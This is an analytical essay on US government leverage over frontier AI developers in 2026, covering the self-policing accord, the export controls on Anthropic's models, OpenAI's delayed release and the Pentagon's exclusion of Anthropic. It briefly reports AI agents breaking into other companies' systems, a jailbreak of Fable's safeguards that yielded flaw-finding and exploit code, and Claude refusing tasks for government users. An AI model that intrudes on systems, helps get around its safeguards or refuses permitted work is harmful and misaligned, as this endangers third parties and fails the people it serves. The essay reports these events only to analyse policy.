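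The companies promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls are meant partly to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. An independent external auditor would assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board would evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the accord also leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

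Some accounts call the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses that name for a four-point plan with the same date, the same six companies and the same promise of "robust internal controls", so the two names almost certainly refer to one document.

The reported terms do not require a company to give the government a model, so the accord adds private audits to government testing rather than replacing it. The participants also differ. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May, while Microsoft had a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord.

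A company that joins pays auditors, uses some of its directors' time and risks an embarrassing report. The size of these burdens depends largely on the company, because the accord does not define who may audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that a company could choose a narrow audit and still keep its promise. Some developers may have to pay for audits anyway, because Illinois has become the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies.

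In return, the companies get public credit for acting responsibly and perhaps a delay in legislation. They also stay on good terms with the president, which some of them had already spent money to achieve. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

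The administration announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Microsoft has not visibly suffered for being absent, but unless the White House asked it to sign, that doesn't show that refusing was safe. Refusing could still have been expensive for some companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). At that valuation, a quarrel with the president that took 1% off the share price would cost shareholders $20 billion, far more than any audit. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had his own reasons to sign, as he was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing development and called the accord "a start".

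Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, Rugaber and colleagues reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

### The charge of de facto licensing

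The administration presents its system as a partnership. Its fact sheet contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's "working hand-in-hand with American industry", and the stated goal is to get the best and safest technology into use quickly. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance likewise praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the September commitments a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks they leave questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

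Speed is the best argument for this approach. The agencies produced a framework in 60 days, while Congress was at an impasse. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the proposals in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete because the technology had changed. But Trump opposes federal legislation, so he is partly responsible for the lack of a statute. The administration could also stay flexible without secrecy by publishing the framework and revising it every month if needed to keep up with the technology.

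Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The reported terms support the word "arbitrary". A developer in the framework faces a classified threshold, undefined terms and reviewers from several offices, and has no right to enforce the order, whereas a company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, find out which office decides and appeal if it loses. The fact sheet claims the administration does not pick "winners and losers", yet the government helps choose which organisations get the most capable models first.

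The evidence for "licensing" is weaker. A licensing regime makes it unlawful to proceed without permission, and nothing in the order does that. Thierer argues that the system works like licensing in practice, which would be true if developers believed they could not safely release a covered model without officials' approval. VandeHei's account suggests they believe this but is too thin to confirm it. A developer could test Thierer's claim by releasing a covered model without offering it for review, but outsiders might not notice because they do not know which models are covered.

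## Export controls as a threat: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, included a disclaimer about licensing. But on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence from his department. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after the company had added a new safeguard and made promises about future models.

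### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this by publishing rules, so any exporter can look up whether a product needs a licence for a particular country. BIS can act faster and more privately by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect without the public notice and comment that a rule usually involves.

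If BIS learns that a chipmaker is about to ship processors to a buyer that works for the Chinese army, it can stop the shipment that day with a letter. A rule might take months, and a public draft would warn the buyer. BIS has regularly used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before imposing broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

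The letter to Anthropic went much further. Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies Lutnick's two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said the department had never used that power before. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach military-intelligence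 users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied this regulation worldwide, including to American allies.

The ban also covered people inside the United States, because the "deemed exports" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreigners under this rule. A French engineer in Boston on a work visa would have lost access to Fable, even if she worked for Anthropic. Read literally, the letter also covered an American using Fable in Paris.

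Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A website can use an internet address to estimate a user's location, but not their citizenship. Even a check that wrongly cleared only one foreigner in a thousand would have let through 50,000 people if 50 million tried to log in, and each could count as an unlicensed export. Shutting the models down was the only safe way to comply immediately. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship data.

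### Doubts about the legal basis

Using a model over the internet probably does not count as exporting it. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points out that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

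The department could still make a plausible case. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's answer that helped someone build a controlled cyberweapon might therefore count as technology. This would justify controlling some answers, but the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers to justify a ban on all foreign access.

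Another possible argument for treating access to a model as an export is that a rival could distill it, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the possibility of extracting a technology from a product does not normally make access to the product an export. For example, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the controlled source code from it.

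Anthropic complied without going to court. A lawsuit might have taken months, and the company would have been without its best models unless a judge quickly suspended the order. It had also recently filed confidentially to go public, and its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because its Canadian staff had lost access, but Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later. The department's legal position was doubtful, but it kept most of its leverage because Anthropic could get its models back sooner by negotiating.

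### From the launch to the shutdown

Before the launch, US government testers, UK AISI and private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, the approval was informal, since Trump's order gave no agency the power to approve or reject models. According to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test case for the order.

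Officials were already uneasy about who was using Mythos. Anthropic had released an earlier version in April to 12 American companies so they could find and fix flaws in their software, and then to about 40 more. The Washington Post reported that the company later told officials it had added about 50 organisations to an administration-approved list of 111 (cited in Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

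Anthropic launched Fable and Mythos on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on 11 June. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had first mentioned it on a White House call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another source, who said that Amazon was responding to an administration request for feedback. If that source is right, officials were already looking for problems with the model.

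What happened next is disputed. Three anonymous officials told Cai and Haslett that the administration had spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In a passage from the same report quoted by the privacy association IAPP, an official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks, then still an adviser to Trump, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

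A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. An official claimed the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The source denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

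Both sides agree that the government asked before it gave an order. They disagree about how long it spent asking, how much it explained and whether Anthropic refused. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had first requested a voluntary pause, what evidence it had shown the company and whether it had followed the public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

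The 90-minute deadline shows how easily the request and the order can be confused. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. But Herrera and Nolan report that the deadline came before the export controls, which matches the account of Fox Business' source. In that version, the deadline was for a request that Anthropic had no legal duty to obey. The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately.

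It is also unclear whether the request was a threat. According to a source familiar with Anthropic, the government had given no earlier sign that it considered exporting Fable a security risk. If officials never even hinted at export controls, Anthropic could not have weighed them when deciding how to respond. The letter would then have penalized Anthropic without warning, though every developer would still have learned from it that export controls could follow the next request.

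The shutdown also hurt parts of the government and its allies. The NSA was using the latest version of Mythos and lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it.

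### The dispute over motive

In his letter, Lutnick said the order was needed because the models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. He did not explain how that would happen or describe the jailbreak. Sacks said publicly that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyberweapon. Anonymous administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single anonymous source for a further reason, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about Fable.

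Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The company says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave foreign spies nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions.

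Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and its comparison covers only what the researchers obtained, which may be less than a determined attacker could get. But officials have not publicly supported their more serious claim in comparable detail. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, though little can be inferred from it about any classified evidence on Chinese access.

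The jailbreak also doesn't explain the whole order. It might justify withdrawing Fable, but it mattered little for Mythos, which selected partners already had without the same safeguards. Concern about who was using Mythos explains that part of the order better. The way Lutnick eased the restrictions fits this reading. He first let approved organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the restrictions on Fable once it had a new filter.

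Some observers suspected that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had motivated the order. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Sacks denied that the dispute played any part and said the administration valued Anthropic's technical skill.

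Hegseth's satisfaction is not evidence that he influenced Lutnick. Revenge alone also would not easily explain why the department lifted the order within three weeks, or why officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. But the earlier dispute may have left officials less patient with Anthropic than with another company. Anonymous officials told Fox Business that their dealings with the company had damaged trust and that it could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. That suggests officials were reacting to how the company dealt with them as well as to the security of its model.

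### Partial relief on 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, but the talks soon stalled. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable stayed offline.

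Lutnick also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the licence requirements if circumstances changed. For a few days, the commerce secretary had formal control over which organisations could use an AI model, which is much closer to licensing than anything in Trump's executive order.

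### The withdrawal letter

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards as well, their judgement makes the original order harder to justify.

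Lutnick announced the withdrawal in a public post, saying the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" suggests that the government's review system is less voluntary than it is supposed to be.

His letter to the company contained more conditions than the post did. Reports by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman and by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describe three commitments. Anthropic published a longer list the same day.

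| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Future models | Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security |
| Security flaws | Proactively detect and address risks | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and share new safeguards for testing |
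| Misuse | Report malicious activity to the government | Report significant misuse and share threat reports before publishing them |
| Research | No reported commitment | Provide dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power |
| Rest of the industry | No reported commitment | Work towards a shared, voluntary standard |
| Failure to comply | The department may reimpose the licence requirement | No penalty mentioned |

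The 26 June letter covered only the two existing models, but the 30 June letter extended Anthropic's commitments to future ones. On 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to act if circumstances changed. On 30 June, he broadened this warning, saying he could reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

This warning probably gave Lutnick no new legal power, since he could already send another letter if the first was lawful, and a warning could not fix the first if it wasn't. But he had now put in writing that the penalty might return if Anthropic stopped cooperating, and few documents connect voluntary cooperation on AI models to a penalty so directly. The warning raises Δp in the participation inequality because it gives Anthropic good reason to think that breaking a commitment would make a new restriction more likely.

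It is less clear whether the warning covers testing. Suppose Anthropic released its next model without giving it to CAISI. Anthropic's published list includes early access, but Lutnick's reported terms refer only to "protocols" for future models. Skipping a test would break a commitment if those protocols included testing. Even if they didn't, Lutnick might argue that "its commitments" included the published list. Anthropic could answer that the new model did not materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, but Lutnick would decide whether to accept that. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. A cautious company would therefore test more than it had strictly promised to.

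Anthropic might well have made many of these promises without the order. It had been giving government testers early access for almost two years, and says it had worked with the administration for ten weeks on the approach behind Trump's executive order. Days before the shutdown, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models judged unacceptably risky in outside assessments. In objecting to the order, Anthropic said that such a power should be based in statute, follow a fair and transparent process and rest on technical facts. The dedicated staff, computing power and early access to threat reports look more like concessions, since Anthropic presented them as an expansion of its earlier work, but the company may also have thought them worthwhile in themselves.

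The formal part of the episode was Lutnick's three letters, which imposed a licence requirement, narrowed it and then withdrew it. The informal pressure began with the request to fix or withdraw Fable and continued through the negotiations over commitments, and some of it outlasted the requirement. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to foreigners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to more partners at home and abroad. The company may have wanted official advice about whom to trust, but after June it also had a strong reason not to add organisations without asking the government.

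The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the Commerce Department restricted the models of a company with which it had a testing agreement. CAISI then tested the new safeguards while another part of the department was deciding whether to lift the restrictions, so Anthropic could hardly treat CAISI as a laboratory with no power over it.

### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

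On 26 June, the same day as the partial relief for Mythos, OpenAI announced that it would not yet release its GPT-5.6 models to the public. OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do, and officials had asked it to start with a limited release. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as agreeing to begin with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Thomas and colleagues describe this as a government request, not an order, and no export restriction accompanied it.

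OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Nextgov reports that the company did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default, and Axios reports that it had called them unsustainable.

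OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models, and it had confidentially filed to go public. Two weeks earlier, its lawyers might have told it that officials had no clear legal way to stop a release. They could still have said so on 26 June, but they would have had to add that the government might stop the release first and defend its authority later. HSF Kramer similarly warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part in the review framework.

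The timing doesn't prove that the order caused the delay. OpenAI may have shared officials' concerns about hacking, and releasing a powerful model to selected partners first was an established practice. Anthropic had done it with Mythos in April without being ordered to, and Trump's executive order also envisaged a release to trusted partners before a wider one. But OpenAI's public objections suggest that it would have preferred a faster release, and it accepted the delay anyway. The June order probably made it easier for officials to get OpenAI to agree, even if they never mentioned the order.

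Other developers would have learned more from the order about the consequences of refusing to withhold a model than about those of refusing a test. Anthropic had cooperated with testing and was punished after officials concluded that it would not withdraw Fable. A company that wanted to avoid the same fate would therefore let CAISI examine its models and also agree to delay a release when officials asked. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the order as effectively creating a licensing regime that could reach other laboratories. OpenAI's delay is consistent with that, although agreeing to one request for a few weeks is not the same as accepting a permanent licensing system.

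The order may also have affected testing abroad. UK AISI had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the 12 June letter barred its staff, as foreigners, from using the model without an American licence. The restriction no longer applied by September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before launch. But after promising to work with Washington on future models, the company may not have wanted to give one to a foreign government before American officials were comfortable with its doing so.

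## Exclusion from government contracts as a threat

Besides restricting a developer's foreign sales through export controls, the government can threaten its domestic sales by excluding it from government contracts. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, three months before the export order. Their dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, not about testing, but it showed other developers what could happen if they refused the government.

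### How a government shuts out a supplier

An agency can simply decline to buy a product. The supplier loses that sale but can still sell to everyone else, including other agencies.

Contract terms can exclude a supplier without naming it. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. A developer that objects to even one lawful use must then accept the provision or lose the contract.

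The president can also instruct every agency to stop using a supplier, so a supplier in a dispute with one department can lose the whole federal market. The Treasury, for example, may have no complaint about the product but will still follow the instruction.

A supply-chain risk designation goes further, because it also covers what other companies sell to the government. Congress gave the Pentagon this power in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. If a foreign intelligence service controlled a maker of network chips, the Pentagon could refuse to buy the chips and still receive them inside a radar built by an American contractor. A designation lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using the supplier in their Pentagon work.

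Contractors remain legally free to use the supplier in their other work, but they may drop it anyway. For example, a contractor that earns $500 million from the Pentagon might be able to switch to another AI developer for $2 million. If staying raised its risk of losing the Pentagon's business by one percentage point, its expected loss would be $5 million, so it would switch. After an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using the company's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

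### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

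In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allowed new forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

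Officials objected to a vendor having any say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call in the middle of an operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national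 security. Hegseth named the penalties and the deadline, whereas officials often keep their threats vague.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

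The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### The cost to Anthropic

The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times the agreement's average annual value.

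More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its nonmilitary work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic prepared the estimate for a lawsuit, and it covers Trump's and Hegseth's broad orders as well as the formal designation. Lin suspended those measures on 26 March, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right. Government lawyers later pointed to Anthropic's growth that spring as evidence that the designation had not hurt its reputation. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

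### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took its other claims to the district court in California.

| | 2010 Pentagon power (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
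|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" covered technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Advance notice, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
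| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case, so Anthropic had court protection only from the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

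### The California ruling

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin replied that Anthropic had restricted these uses for two years, during which the Pentagon had given it a top-secret facility clearance and never recorded a supply-chain concern. Hegseth raised the possibility of a designation only after the disagreement became public. In his announcement he accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

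Lin also found the security rationale implausible. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it. She thought it strange that officials had pursued a contract with a supposed saboteur and later discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work.

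Anthropic also won on other grounds. Lin held that the 2010 power covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about a contract. Lin also held that the Pentagon had violated due process by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that it had not explained why less intrusive measures would fail. The Pentagon's risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although its own rules assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

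Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason not to buy Claude for weapons systems, but it does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's announcement required.

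### The appeals ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act. He wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. This left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

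The two courts interpreted much of this evidence differently. According to Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, questioned a use of Claude. The company did nothing to stop the operation, and before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

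Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards, which he considered sufficient. He found no First Amendment violation because Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

The wording of the statutes may partly explain the conflict between the rulings, since a company can more easily count as "any person" who might "manipulate" a product than as an "adversary" who might "subvert" one. The wording does not explain why the courts disagree about motive, where each has a plausible answer for part of what happened. Anthropic's refusal could explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but retaliation better explains why the government cut off agencies with no military role and tried to cut off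 contractors' private business.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition, but this is almost certainly an error, since that was the majority's position.

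The main disagreement over remedies also emerged at the hearing. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the California case, the government added that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover Anthropic's work as a subcontractor. This is the best argument for a designation, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred.

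The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

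On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 act stands. The September ruling did not revive Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, which were part of the California case.

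### Whether federal buyers require testing

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business for reasons other than refusing tests. It had been working with CAISI since 2024, and the Pentagon was also testing its models. The case is good evidence that the government will carry out a threat of exclusion and that the loss (L in the participation inequality) can be very large, but it provides little evidence about Δp, the added risk of punishment from refusing a test.

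The closest official link between testing and procurement is an agreement that CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced on 18 March 2026. According to NIST (2026), the agreement will produce guidelines for assessing AI systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests. The work supports USAi, a GSA platform where government employees can try models before their agencies decide what to buy. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June.

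GSA says the agreement will help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. The agreement's announced purpose is to improve how buyers evaluate products, which is different from requiring developers to give CAISI every new model before release. A buyer can usually wait until a model is released to test it.

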